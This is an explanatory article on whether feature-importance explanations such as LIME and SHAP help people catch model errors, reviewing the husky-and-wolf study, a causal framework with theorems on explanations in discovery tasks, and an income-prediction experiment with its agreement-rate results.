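# Measuring whether feature-importance explanations help people detect model errors

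## What feature-importance explanations are meant to do for someone checking a model

A feature-importance explanation shows which inputs most influenced one prediction of a machine-learning model. It usually appears next to the prediction, on the screen of a person who makes the final decision. Suppose that person has to judge whether a stranger earns more than $50,000 a year. The screen shows a short profile (24 years old, master's degree), the model's prediction (below $50,000) and a highlight on the feature that influenced the prediction most, in this case age. The person must accept or reject the prediction. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put 242 crowdworkers in nearly this position. Whether the highlight helps depends on whether it improves error detection, which means rejecting the model's wrong predictions more often than its correct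 ones.

### How LIME and SHAP compute the weights

Most feature-importance explanations start by giving each input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, count such scores among the most common ways of explaining a model after training, and give LIME and SHAP as well-known examples.

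Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs no access to the model's insides. It only has to be able to run the model, and it proceeds roughly like this:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some parts switched off at random (words deleted from a text, patches of an image greyed out).
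2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to those outputs, in which copies close to the original case count for more and only a handful of parts may carry a weight.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME picks the simple model g that makes Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² small, where f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy of the case, z′ lists which parts the copy kept, and π(z) is larger the closer the copy is to the original case. The explanation describes how the model behaves near this one case and may be quite wrong about how it behaves elsewhere.

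SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a base value, the average output of the model when none of the features are known, and divides the distance between that and the actual prediction among the features. Take the 24-year-old again, with invented numbers. The model outputs a probability of earning more than $50,000, and the base value is 0.40. With only the master's degree filled in, the expected output is 0.65. With only the age filled in, it is 0.15. With both, it is 0.30. How much credit each feature gets depends on which one goes in first, so SHAP tries every order and takes the average:

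| Order | Education adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | +0.25 | −0.35 |
| Age first | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Average | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The pieces sum to 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.30. This is under one half, so the model predicts "below $50,000". Age has the larger share, so it is highlighted. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only additive division with three properties: the shares sum exactly to the prediction, an absent feature has a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. LIME's weights have the same additive form, but with its usual settings they can violate the first or third property.

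These scores are easy to over-interpret. The −0.30 compares being 24 with not knowing the age, so it doesn't show what the model would output for the same person at 34. In the interviews behind *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants nonetheless took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as a hint about which way to change that feature. A score of zero can also be mistaken for a sign that the model ignores the feature. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the average, so a person of exactly average age gets a zero for age however heavily the model weighs it.

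### The hope, and the huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the purpose of these explanations with a doctor reviewing a model's prediction of flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use what they know about flu to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a model that had learned to rely on patient ID numbers. That would be hard to find from the predictions alone, but an explanation with "patient ID" at the top would reveal it. The hope is that people will catch wrong predictions by noticing that the model used the wrong inputs.

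It is reasonable to hope that feature-importance explanations will help people detect model errors, but they have not always helped in practice. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report a trial in which neither LIME nor SHAP improved professional fraud analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's score alone.

An experiment in the LIME paper made famous the hope that explanations could help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow (or a light background at the bottom) and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate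 course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten images. The number who trusted the algorithm fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

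Twenty-seven students is a small sample, and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, later ran a larger version with comparison groups, in which participants had to predict the output of a biased husky-and-wolf classifier on new images. By the last session, people who had trained without explanations got 62.9% right, and people who had trained with heatmaps from the Grad-CAM method got 84.1%. So heatmaps can help people discover a shortcut like snow. The same team also tested ordinary photographs, half of them misclassified by the model, and participants did about as well without explanations as with the best of six methods.

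*LIMEtree* (2020) raised a problem with using LIME on pictures of snow. LIME can hide a patch of an image by painting it in its average colour, but for snow that colour is off-white, so the patch may still look like snow. This is a good reason to be careful with LIME on such pictures, but it only slightly weakens the claim that the 2016 classifier relied on snow, because the classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs shows the same dependence.

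For error detection, the bigger limitation is that the students already had the right answers. Someone who can recognise a husky doesn't need a heatmap to see that "wolf" is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues make this point about the debugging demonstrations in the LIME paper, which in their reading rely on the person knowing the truth. The heatmap showed the students why the classifier made its mistakes. The students also judged the classifier as a whole and were not asked to identify which predictions were wrong.

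Snow is also easy to spot when an explanation highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had 200 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut. Among participants who weren't warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a defective model was 4 for those who saw only predictions and 3, the midpoint of the scale, for those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. With a warning, the SmoothGrad median was still 3.

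### What the checker brings along

People already have beliefs about the task when they see an explanation. Researchers in this area use "intuition" for any belief or knowledge a person brings to the decision, correct or not. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud while judging incomes with a model's help. One participant used intuition to reject a prediction about a truck driver, reasoning that drivers who haul private goods earn rather well.

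How useful intuition is depends on the task. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguished emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, human judgement supplies the true answer, as when people name the object in a photograph. In a discovery task, the true answer comes from the world and people do not reliably know it, as when they judge whether a defendant will commit a crime while on bail, whether a hotel review is fake, or whether a stranger earns more than $50,000. Lai and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. Telling huskies from wolves is near the emulation end. Detecting fake reviews is well towards the discovery end, since people who had studied a tutorial, but had no help from a model while deciding, were about 60% accurate, while the models scored above 85%.

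Overreliance is accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. If the model predicts that the 24-year-old earns below $50,000, a checker who accepts the prediction is overrelying if she in fact earns $70,000, and one who rejects it is underrelying if she earns $30,000. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, uses the terms in the same sense. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested an AI assistant on court work, used a stricter definition of overreliance, counting the acceptance of a wrong recommendation only where unassisted reviewers had got the same item right.

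The goal is complementary performance, where person and model together are more accurate than either alone. In the income task of Chen, Liao and colleagues, people working alone were right 61.1% of the time, and the model was right on 62.5% of the cases they saw. People scored 60.6% when shown the model's prediction and a LIME bar chart, and 71.1% when shown the prediction and two similar past cases with their true incomes. Only the last result is complementary performance, and with 26 participants spread over two tasks, these figures illustrate the idea more than they measure the effect. Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show how the team improved. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that a team can improve by telling good advice from bad, or just by taking correct advice more often, and accuracy alone does not separate the two.

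### Four situations, none of them decisive

Suppose the checker believes that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. On her own, she would guess that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earns more than $50,000. Prediction consistency is whether the model's prediction matches her guess. Explanation relevance is whether the explanation highlights education, which she considers more important, or age. Below, "irrelevant" always means irrelevant according to her beliefs.

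| | Explanation names education (relevant) | Explanation names age (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: above $50,000 (fits) | Expected answer, sensible reason | Expected answer, odd reason |
| Prediction: below $50,000 (contradicts) | Surprising answer, sensible reason | Surprising answer, odd reason |

Real cases do not line up along a scale from "accept" at the top left of the table to "reject" at the bottom right.

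When the prediction and its explanation both seem right to the checker, she has learned that the model's prediction matches her own. Some 24-year-olds with master's degrees earn very little, and if this person is one of them, both predictions are wrong and nothing on the screen will show her the error.

In most of the husky-and-wolf predictions, the model gave the expected answer for an odd reason. The background decided all ten predictions, and eight were right. A checker who could not recognise the animals and rejected every prediction based on the background would have rejected those eight along with the two wrong ones.

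The LIME paper also includes a surprising prediction with a sensible explanation. Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which is a reasonable part of the image to rely on even though the label was wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the explanation would still raise trust in the classifier, because it was not behaving unreasonably. In the income task, a surprising prediction with a sensible explanation could just as well be correct, because the checker may be the one who is mistaken.

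Rejecting the model's prediction can be a mistake even in the bottom right corner, where it looks safest. It is the correct choice for the husky in the snow. But Lai and colleagues worked with reviews of Chicago hotels, and "Chicago" was one of the words most strongly associated with fake reviews. This looks like a glitch to most readers, but a decent explanation is that people who make up a hotel stay tend to mention the city because they have no specific places to mention. A reader who found such a review convincing, saw "Chicago" highlighted and overruled the model would often be rejecting a correct prediction.

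The SHAP arithmetic above shows why. The 0.40, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.30 all come from running the model, and they would be the same whether the stranger actually earned $30,000 or $70,000. Any clue about a model error has to come from what the checker knows about how age and education relate to real incomes. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove this formally.

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what drove the prediction. Baer and colleagues note that the people who receive explanations cannot verify this. Adebayo and colleagues found that the feature-attribution methods they tested on X-ray models tended to highlight a hospital tag in the image even when the model did not use it. A checker who rejects a prediction because the tag is highlighted may be reacting to a flaw in the explanation method rather than in the model.

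## Working out in advance whether an explanation can reveal an error

Before running an experiment, a researcher can work out whether an explanation could help someone detect errors. In their framework for this, Chen, Feng and colleagues separate the true answer, the model's answer and the model's error, and trace what a person could learn about each from what is on the screen.

### The truth, the model and the gap between them

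The framework starts with three functions:

- The task decision boundary, f, gives the true answer for each case. For a stranger's profile X, f(X) is whether that person really earns more than $50,000.
- The model decision boundary, g, gives the model's prediction for each case.
- The model error, z, is 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree.

(In the LIME formula above, f stood for the model. From here on it stands for the truth.)

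Each person has their own versions of the functions, fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, where H stands for the intuitions they bring to the task. Suppose the 24-year-old with the master's degree really earns $70,000 and the model predicts "below $50,000". The prediction is wrong, so z is 1. A checker who hasn't seen the prediction may guess that the 24-year-old earns more than $50,000 and that the model will predict the same. She is right about f but wrong about g and z.

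Experimenters can measure gᴴ by asking people what the model will predict, fᴴ by asking them for a final answer, and zᴴ by recording whether they accept the model's prediction. Chen, Feng and colleagues sorted the measures from 32 earlier studies into these three categories and knew of no behavioural measure that fell outside them.

Someone who sees a prediction and knows it is wrong also knows the correct answer if only two answers are possible, but if there are more, they still have to choose among the rest.

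### What changes when the prediction is on the screen

The framework uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One side of the diagram shows the facts. The profile and the model together determine the prediction, and the prediction and the true answer together determine the error. The other side shows the person, whose intuitions H influence her beliefs about the prediction, the true answer and the error. At first, no arrow runs from these three facts to her beliefs about them, so once the profile is fixed, any match between her beliefs and the facts has to come from her intuitions.

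An operator called "show" connects the two sides by making a fact known to the person. Showing her the prediction adds an arrow from the prediction to her belief about it and deletes every other arrow into that belief, because she no longer has to guess. The standard operator in causal diagrams, "do", sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas "show" changes only what she knows about the variable.

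Chen, Feng and colleagues also apply "show" to the truth, as a way of describing emulation tasks. Nobody displays the answer in such a task, but people know it anyway. This gives four situations:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation task | Knows the truth, must guess the prediction | Knows both, so sees every error |
| Discovery task | Must guess both | Knows the prediction, must guess the truth |

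The income task belongs in the bottom right cell, where a checker can reject a prediction in two ways. She may notice something wrong with the prediction and change her answer because of it, or she may have had a different answer all along and conclude that the model must be mistaken. Her clicks are the same in both cases, so experimental data cannot separate them without further assumptions.

### What an explanation offers someone who knows nothing about the task

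LIME and SHAP both generate explanations by running the model, so in the diagram an arrow points to the explanation from g but not from f. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove two theorems about such explanations.

By Theorem 1, when the prediction is hidden, an explanation made from g alone can improve a person's understanding of the model, that is, raise the correlation between the prediction and her guess at it. Before she sees the explanation, nothing connects her guess to the prediction once the profile is fixed. The explanation connects them, because g produces the explanation and the explanation changes her guess. SHAP is a trivial example, because anyone who sees the base value and the shares can add them up to get the model's output.

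The theorem concerns the best that a perfectly rational reader could do, but even that reader can't answer some questions about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a base value) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). SHAP is both. For any score such a method gives a feature, there is one model whose output rises with that feature near the case in question and another whose output falls, and both receive that score. So the −0.30 for age in the SHAP example doesn't show whether one more year would raise or lower the output. A reader who has only the score may do no better than guessing.

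Theorem 2 covers the case where the prediction is on the screen, which is the one that matters for catching errors. Without intuitions about the task, an explanation made from g alone cannot improve a person's understanding of the truth or of the model's error beyond what the prediction already gives her. The argument has four steps:

1. In an emulation task she already knows the truth. Once she sees the prediction, she also knows whether it is wrong, so there is nothing left for an explanation to add.
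2. In a discovery task she doesn't know the truth. But the profile and the model fully determine the explanation, so it would be the same whatever the stranger earns.
3. The prediction is, by assumption, the best answer that g can give for this profile. There is no better answer inside the model that could leak out through the explanation.
4. Someone with no intuitions about the task can therefore do no better than accept every prediction.

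It follows (Corollary 2.1) that complementary performance in a discovery task is impossible without some assumption about people's intuitions. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and a checker who can't tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones rejects a random share r of all its predictions. Her accuracy is 0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r = 0.8 − 0.6r. Rejecting one prediction in ten lowers it to 74%, and she does best by rejecting none.

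Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The model predicts "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that this string pushes the model towards "sports", as Theorem 1 allows, but not what sports are or whether the text is about them. If the text were about a president who had a basketball court built, and the right label were "politics", the highlight would look the same to the alien.

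Step 2 of the argument, that an explanation carries no information because the profile and the model determine it, is weaker than it looks. The profile and the model also determine the prediction, which is still useful to people. No real checker has the whole model in her head, so she can learn something from an explanation. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which is an assumption.

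Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, found that explanations can carry information about errors that the model's confidence does not. They gave a question-answering model passages with a misleading sentence added at the end, then tried to predict whether each answer was right. A cut-off on the model's confidence was correct 62.6% of the time. A program trained on 500 marked examples, using the model's top probabilities and simple properties of the text, reached 63.6%. Adding LIME weights, totalled by type of word, raised this to 70.3%. The model's answers tended to be more reliable when proper nouns in the question had a lot of weight. On two other sets of questions, LIME added only about one percentage point.

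This is compatible with Theorem 2, because the 500 marked examples supplied the truth from outside the model. Without them, nobody could tell whether heavy weights on proper nouns were a good or bad sign. A record of past successes and failures can therefore substitute for intuition. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose including f and z in explanations, for example by adding that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

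### How intuitions restore the link to error

An explanation can prompt a checker who knows something about the task to draw on two kinds of intuition. Intuitions about relevance concern which features should count. If a prediction of reoffending depends on the defendant's race, she can object that race shouldn't be used. Intuitions about mechanism concern the direction in which a feature should push the prediction. If the model predicts reoffending because the defendant is highly educated, a checker who believes that education makes reoffending less likely has a reason to doubt the prediction, even though she considers education relevant. She would also have reason to doubt a prediction of low income based on a master's degree.

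These beliefs do little to help her judge a prediction until she sees the explanation. She may be certain that race is a bad basis for the prediction but not know whether the model used it. In the diagram, an arrow now runs from the explanation to her intuitions, and a dashed line connects her intuitions to the model's error. The dashed line is an assumption, which holds only if the things that strike her as odd are more common among wrong predictions.

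Odd-looking explanations may have to be much more common among a model's errors than among its right predictions before rejecting them improves a checker's accuracy. Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its explanation looks odd to the checker in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 20 of the 80 right ones. Her intuition is good, since odd explanations are twice as common among the errors. But only 10 of the 30 predictions with odd explanations are wrong, so rejecting all 30 would lower her accuracy from 80% to 70%. The model makes four right predictions for every wrong one, so odd explanations would have to be more than four times as common among the errors for rejecting them to raise her accuracy. A checker can therefore detect errors and still make worse decisions than if she had accepted every prediction.

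An explanation might also teach a new intuition. When a model highlights the word "Chicago" in a fake hotel review, a reader may dismiss the highlight as a glitch, activating an old intuition that misleads her here. But she may instead work out that the city's name stands in for missing details, and she can apply that insight to the next review with or without a model. Chen, Feng and colleagues call this expanding intuitions, and they draw it as an arrow from the explanation to the person's intuitions at the next point in time.

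A reader can draw more than one conclusion from the same highlight. The data set that Lai and colleagues used contains 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that crowdworkers invented, all for 20 hotels in Chicago. If she concludes that the word "Chicago" indicates a fake review, she has learned something about these 1,600 reviews, but the conclusion that vagueness indicates a fake might also hold for hotels in other cities. To prefer the second conclusion, she needs some prior understanding of how people lie, so she relies on intuitions she already has even when forming a new one.

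Lai and colleagues tried to teach such patterns with tutorials. In some, people judged ten example reviews and were shown the true label, the model's prediction and the words that influenced it after each one. In another, they read guidelines, for example that genuine reviews are more specific about the layout of a place. People did better after every type of tutorial than without one, but the gain was modest and statistically significant for only two types. The examples came with true labels, so even this modest gain required more information than an explanation of the model provides.

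### Whether balanced weights can serve as a warning

Someone without task knowledge could still spot a possible error from an explanation's weights alone. If the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancel out, the prediction may be a close call, and close calls are more often wrong.

This method doesn't always work, because SHAP values that cancel out show only that the output is close to the base value. In the income task, the base value is 0.40, which is fairly close to the cut-off of 0.5. For a disease that affects one patient in fifty, the base value would be about 0.02, so SHAP values that cancel out would accompany a confident prediction of "healthy".

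When the base value is close to the cut-off, the alien can tell from balanced weights that a prediction is unusually likely to be wrong, provided it knows from experience that predictions near the cut-off are wrong more often. Say the output is 0.45, the model predicts "below $50,000", and 45% of people with that output earn more. The alien should still accept the prediction, because it has a 55% chance of being right. Under the best-prediction assumption, balanced weights can therefore be a reason to doubt the prediction but not to change the answer.

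Whether this breaks Theorem 2 depends on how we interpret zᴴ. If zᴴ is a yes-or-no judgement, the theorem holds, because the alien's best judgement is still "not an error". Chen, Feng and colleagues also allow zᴴ to be probabilistic. In that case, the alien's estimate of the chance of error has improved, and the part of the theorem about model error fails, unless the screen already shows the 0.45 next to the prediction. Such a warning is useful in practice if the checker can pass the case to a colleague, or if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

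Data from Chen, Liao and colleagues can be used to check how well a balanced explanation signals a model error. They called an explanation balanced if the gap between its total positive and total negative weight was in the lowest quarter of the cases they used. The counts they report for the income task add up to 20 errors in 33 balanced cases and 19 in the other 71. In their second task, guessing people's professions from online biographies, the model was wrong on 21 of 31 balanced cases and 18 of the other 73. The model was therefore wrong more often on balanced cases in both tasks, but few participants remarked on this.

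On these income cases, someone who rejected every balanced prediction and accepted the rest would have been right on 72 of 104 (69%), compared with 62.5% for the model. This looks like complementary performance from a person who knows nothing about incomes, which is impossible according to Corollary 2.1.

The researchers deliberately included extra errors, so the model was wrong on 37.5% of the cases that participants saw, compared with 19.2% of the full test set. About half of its wrong predictions had balanced weights (20 of 39), compared with a fifth of its right ones (13 of 65). If those shares held at the natural error rate, about 38% of balanced predictions would be wrong, and rejecting them all would lower accuracy from 80.8% to about 74.5%. These are rough figures from 13 participants, but they suggest that adding errors to a study can make a reason to doubt the model look like a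 reason to overrule it.

### Calculating how much an explanation could add

The theorems only show whether an explanation can help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much it could help. The researcher lists the possible states of the world s and the possible actions a, and assigns a payoff u(a, s) to each combination. The calculation also requires a data set that pairs the information available in each case with the true state.

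The yardstick is an ideal agent who knows every frequency in that data set and always picks the best action. If the agent sees a piece of information V, which takes the value v in a given case, its average payoff is

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ].

R(∅) is what the agent gets if it sees nothing about individual cases and has to take the same action every time. Guo and colleagues then define three values:

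| Value | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | Cases with known answers |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | Also A, people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural | B − B₀ | An experiment |

X stands for the features of the case, and B and B₀ are the average payoffs people actually achieve with and without the explanation.

The first formula deliberately omits the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, since it can already extract all the relevant information. They also conclude, in agreement with Theorem 2, that an agent who has no idea how features or predictions relate to the truth cannot benefit unless the explanation directly includes something like the probability that the prediction is correct. Explanations are for people in between, who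 know something about the task but can't extract everything from the profile by themselves. To compare particular explanations E, a researcher can calculate R(E) − R(∅), the value of the explanation alone, and R(A, E) − R(A), the value it adds to people's own decisions.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A researcher has 100 past income predictions and knows the true incomes. The action is to accept or reject, with a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. There are no participants yet, so a rule stands in for the checker: she rejects any prediction that doesn't match the stranger's education. (Guo and colleagues did something similar in a medical example, where a rule applied to radiology reports stood in for the doctors.)

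| Checker's own decision | Feature highlighted | Model right | Model wrong | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Education | 45 | 5 | Accept |
| Accept | Age | 15 | 5 | Accept |
| Reject | Education | 9 | 6 | Accept |
| Reject | Age | 3 | 12 | Reject |

The model is right in 72 of 100 cases, so accepting every prediction gives R(∅) = 0.72. An agent who sees only the explanation knows which feature it highlights. When that feature is education, the model is right in 54 cases and wrong in 11. When it is age, the model is right in 18 and wrong in 17. Accepting is the better choice for both features, so R(E) is also 0.72, and the explanation alone does not improve the agent's score.

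The checker alone is right 78 times (60 correct acceptances and 18 correct rejections), so R(A) = 0.78. Taking the best action in each row gives 45 + 15 + 9 + 12 = 81 correct decisions, so R(A, E) = 0.81. The same highlight can therefore raise her accuracy by up to three percentage points when she combines it with her own judgement.

The whole gain comes from the third row, where the checker objects to the prediction but the model relied on education. If she accepts the prediction in those cases, she catches only 12 errors instead of 18, but she wrongly rejects 3 correct predictions instead of 12. In this example the explanation helps by reducing underreliance, which is not what people usually hope explanations will do.

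Suppose also that an ideal agent with the full profile, including occupation and working hours, would score 0.88. The theoretical value is then 0.16 and the human-complementary value is 0.10. The highlight supplies 0.03 of that 0.10 directly, and the other 0.07 is available only if the explanation prompts the checker to make better use of the profile. If an experiment later showed accuracy rising from 78% to 79%, participants would have gained a third of the 0.03 that the highlight itself could supply. If the model already made the best possible use of the profile, accepting its prediction would be the best action in every row, and no explanation could improve on that unless the checker knew something about the stranger that the profile left out.

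Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's prediction, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. In the example table, however, the highlight has some value even though it never lets a person verify a prediction, since every row contains both right and wrong predictions. Guo and colleagues reject the verifiability requirement for the related reason that it ignores how explanations, predictions and features are correlated. If "verify" only means shifting the odds that a prediction is right, the two positions differ much less.

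The calculation is harder with text or images because almost every case is unique, so an ideal agent could memorise the answers and score 100%. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar cases and checking that the agent scores about as well on cases it hasn't seen. The benchmark then depends on the grouping. It may also no longer be an upper limit if participants see the original cases, which contain more detail than the groups preserve.

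Guo and colleagues tried the method on two finished studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and the calculation gave both heatmaps and similar past reviews a moderate human-complementary value. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with heatmaps and by 8 with past reviews. It also rose by 7 points with heatmaps that highlighted random words, so the choice of words may have contributed little to the gain. In the other study, people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The calculation showed that almost none of the explanations could add anything to people's own decisions, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. They say their method would have predicted this failure, but they already had the results when they did the calculation. Predicting the results of a study before it is run would be a better test.

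## Crossing explanation relevance with prediction consistency in an experiment

Theorem 2 implies that an explanation can help someone check a prediction only if they have some intuition about the task, so an experiment on explanations has to establish what people's intuitions are. Chen, Feng and colleagues tried to control these intuitions. They picked a task on which most people have opinions, asked participants for theirs, and then showed them predictions and explanations that matched or contradicted those opinions. They disguised the same task for a second group, so that these participants would have little to rely on except the AI.

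### An income task with no model behind it

Participants judged whether people earned more or less than $50,000 a year, and each profile gave only education and age. With only two features, it is easy to work out what someone's beliefs about them imply. For example, a participant who thinks that both raise income but education matters more will probably rely on education when the two suggest different answers.

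Chen, Feng and colleagues made up the predictions and explanations themselves and presented them as the output of an AI, a method researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz design. This let them show every combination equally often, including ones that a real model might rarely produce, such as predicting a high income for a 24-year-old because of her age. As a result, the experiment can't show how often people would meet each combination in practice. The experiment also has no right answers, because the published list of profiles contains no true incomes, although the consent form offered an extra cent for every correct guess.

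Participants read in the instructions that about half of the people earned above $50,000, that the AI was imperfect, and that the explanation would hopefully help them find its mistakes. The instructions also described the AI as using "education, age, and many other factors". This gave participants a reason to defer to the AI even when the profile suggested the opposite answer, since it supposedly had more information about the person than they did.

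The researchers recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They put 136 in the regular group, which saw education and age, and 106 in the anonymised group, which saw the disguised version. Half of the participants finished the whole study, including the surveys, within 3.32 minutes, which is less than 25 seconds for each of the eight profiles.

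### Finding out what participants believe

Before seeing any profiles, participants in the regular group said whether they thought income rises with education, falls with it, or does neither, and then did the same for age. They also said which of the two features is more indicative of income and how confident they were in that choice. Seventy of the 136 gave the answers the researchers had assumed, which were that income rises with both features and that education is more indicative. The tests of how people react to explanations use only these 70.

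Direct questions are quick, but they measure general beliefs, and the experiment depends on what a participant would say about a particular person. Someone can believe that education matters more than age and still doubt that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earns $50,000, perhaps because many people that age have just left university. Chen, Feng and colleagues never asked participants for an answer without the AI, so when they treat a prediction as consistent with a participant's intuition, they are inferring what that participant would have said.

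An alternative is to collect an unaided answer to each case first. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used a version of this called a judge-advisor system, in which people answer, see the advice, and answer again. The researcher then knows for each case whether the advice matched the person's first answer and whether the person changed their answer after seeing it.

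Unfortunately, asking first also changes how people treat the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared the two orders in radiology. Participants who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to seek a colleague's second opinion.

Other studies of whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites one that found no significant difference in accuracy, although people were 65% more likely to revise their answers when they had answered first. It also cites studies in which answering first reduced overreliance, and others in which experts who answered first used the AI less even though it was more accurate than they were. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025),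 which used the two-step method, adds that recording a choice forces people to make one, when they might otherwise have looked at the AI's suggestion with an open mind.

An unaided-answer step would therefore probably have lowered agreement in the income experiment. A researcher could avoid this by asking a separate group for unaided answers to the same profiles, but that would give only the usual answer to each profile, not each participant's own. Asking the participants themselves a week earlier would give both, if they forgot the profiles by the time of the experiment.

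Chen, Liao and colleagues had their 26 participants think aloud, which can reveal intuitions that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. They found three kinds of intuition, about the outcome, the features, and what the AI is bad at. The four questions in the income experiment cover only intuitions about features. But thinking aloud may make people engage more with explanations, and it is hard to do with hundreds of people. The 26 participants were also unusual, since 73% had graduate degrees and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

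A yes-or-no measure of relevance works when there are two features, but real models often have dozens. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) proposed a graded measure for employment counsellors who assess job seekers. The measure compares the features a counsellor considers strong causes with those that have the largest SHAP values. The paper predicted that counsellors who see the SHAP values would be more confident the more the two sets overlap.

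### The eight profiles

Each participant in the regular group saw eight profiles in random order, one from each row of this table. The last three columns apply to someone with the assumed beliefs.

| Profile | Person | Prediction | Feature named | Prediction consistent? | Explanation relevant? | Mechanism as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Master's, 24 or 25 | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
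| B | Middle school, 46 or 49 | Below | Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Master's, 23 or 26 | Below | Age | No | No | Yes |
| D | Middle school, 47 or 48 | Above | Age | No | No | Yes |
| E | Master's, 23 or 26 | Below | Education | No | Yes | No |
| F | Middle school, 47 or 48 | Above | Education | No | Yes | No |
| G | Master's, 24 or 25 | Above | Age | Yes | No | No |
| H | Middle school, 46 or 49 | Below | Age | Yes | No | No |

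The mechanism is as expected when people would expect the named feature to push income in the direction of the prediction. For example, someone who thinks income rises with age would expect the AI to predict a low income because a person is young, as it does in profile C, but not a high income for the same reason, as it does in profile G.

Every profile combines high education with low age, or low education with high age. Chen, Feng and colleagues left out people who are high or low on both because both features then lead to the same guess, whichever one a participant considers more important. They also expected participants to ignore the AI on such easy cases.

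The two ages in each row come from two versions of the materials, and each participant saw one version. Across the two versions, A and G show the same people with the same prediction and differ only in the named feature. The same is true of B and H.

### What participants did

The outcome was the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the participant's final answer matched the AI's prediction. Each of the 70 participants gave two answers per cell, so every cell had 140 answers.

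| | Relevant explanation (education) | Irrelevant explanation (age) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent prediction | 90.71% (A and B, 127 answers) | 83.57% (G and H, 117 answers) |
| Inconsistent prediction | 22.14% (E and F, 31 answers) | 25.00% (C and D, 35 answers) |

Chen, Feng and colleagues ran three paired t-tests, each comparing the same people's agreement in two cells:

| Comparison | Difference | t | p |
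|---|---|---|---|
| AB against CD, reported as the effect of relevance | 65.71 points | 14.25 | < 0.001 |
| AB against EF, reported as the effect of mechanism | 68.57 points | 15.01 | < 0.001 |
| AB against GH, with the prediction held constant | 7.14 points | 2.44 | 0.017 |

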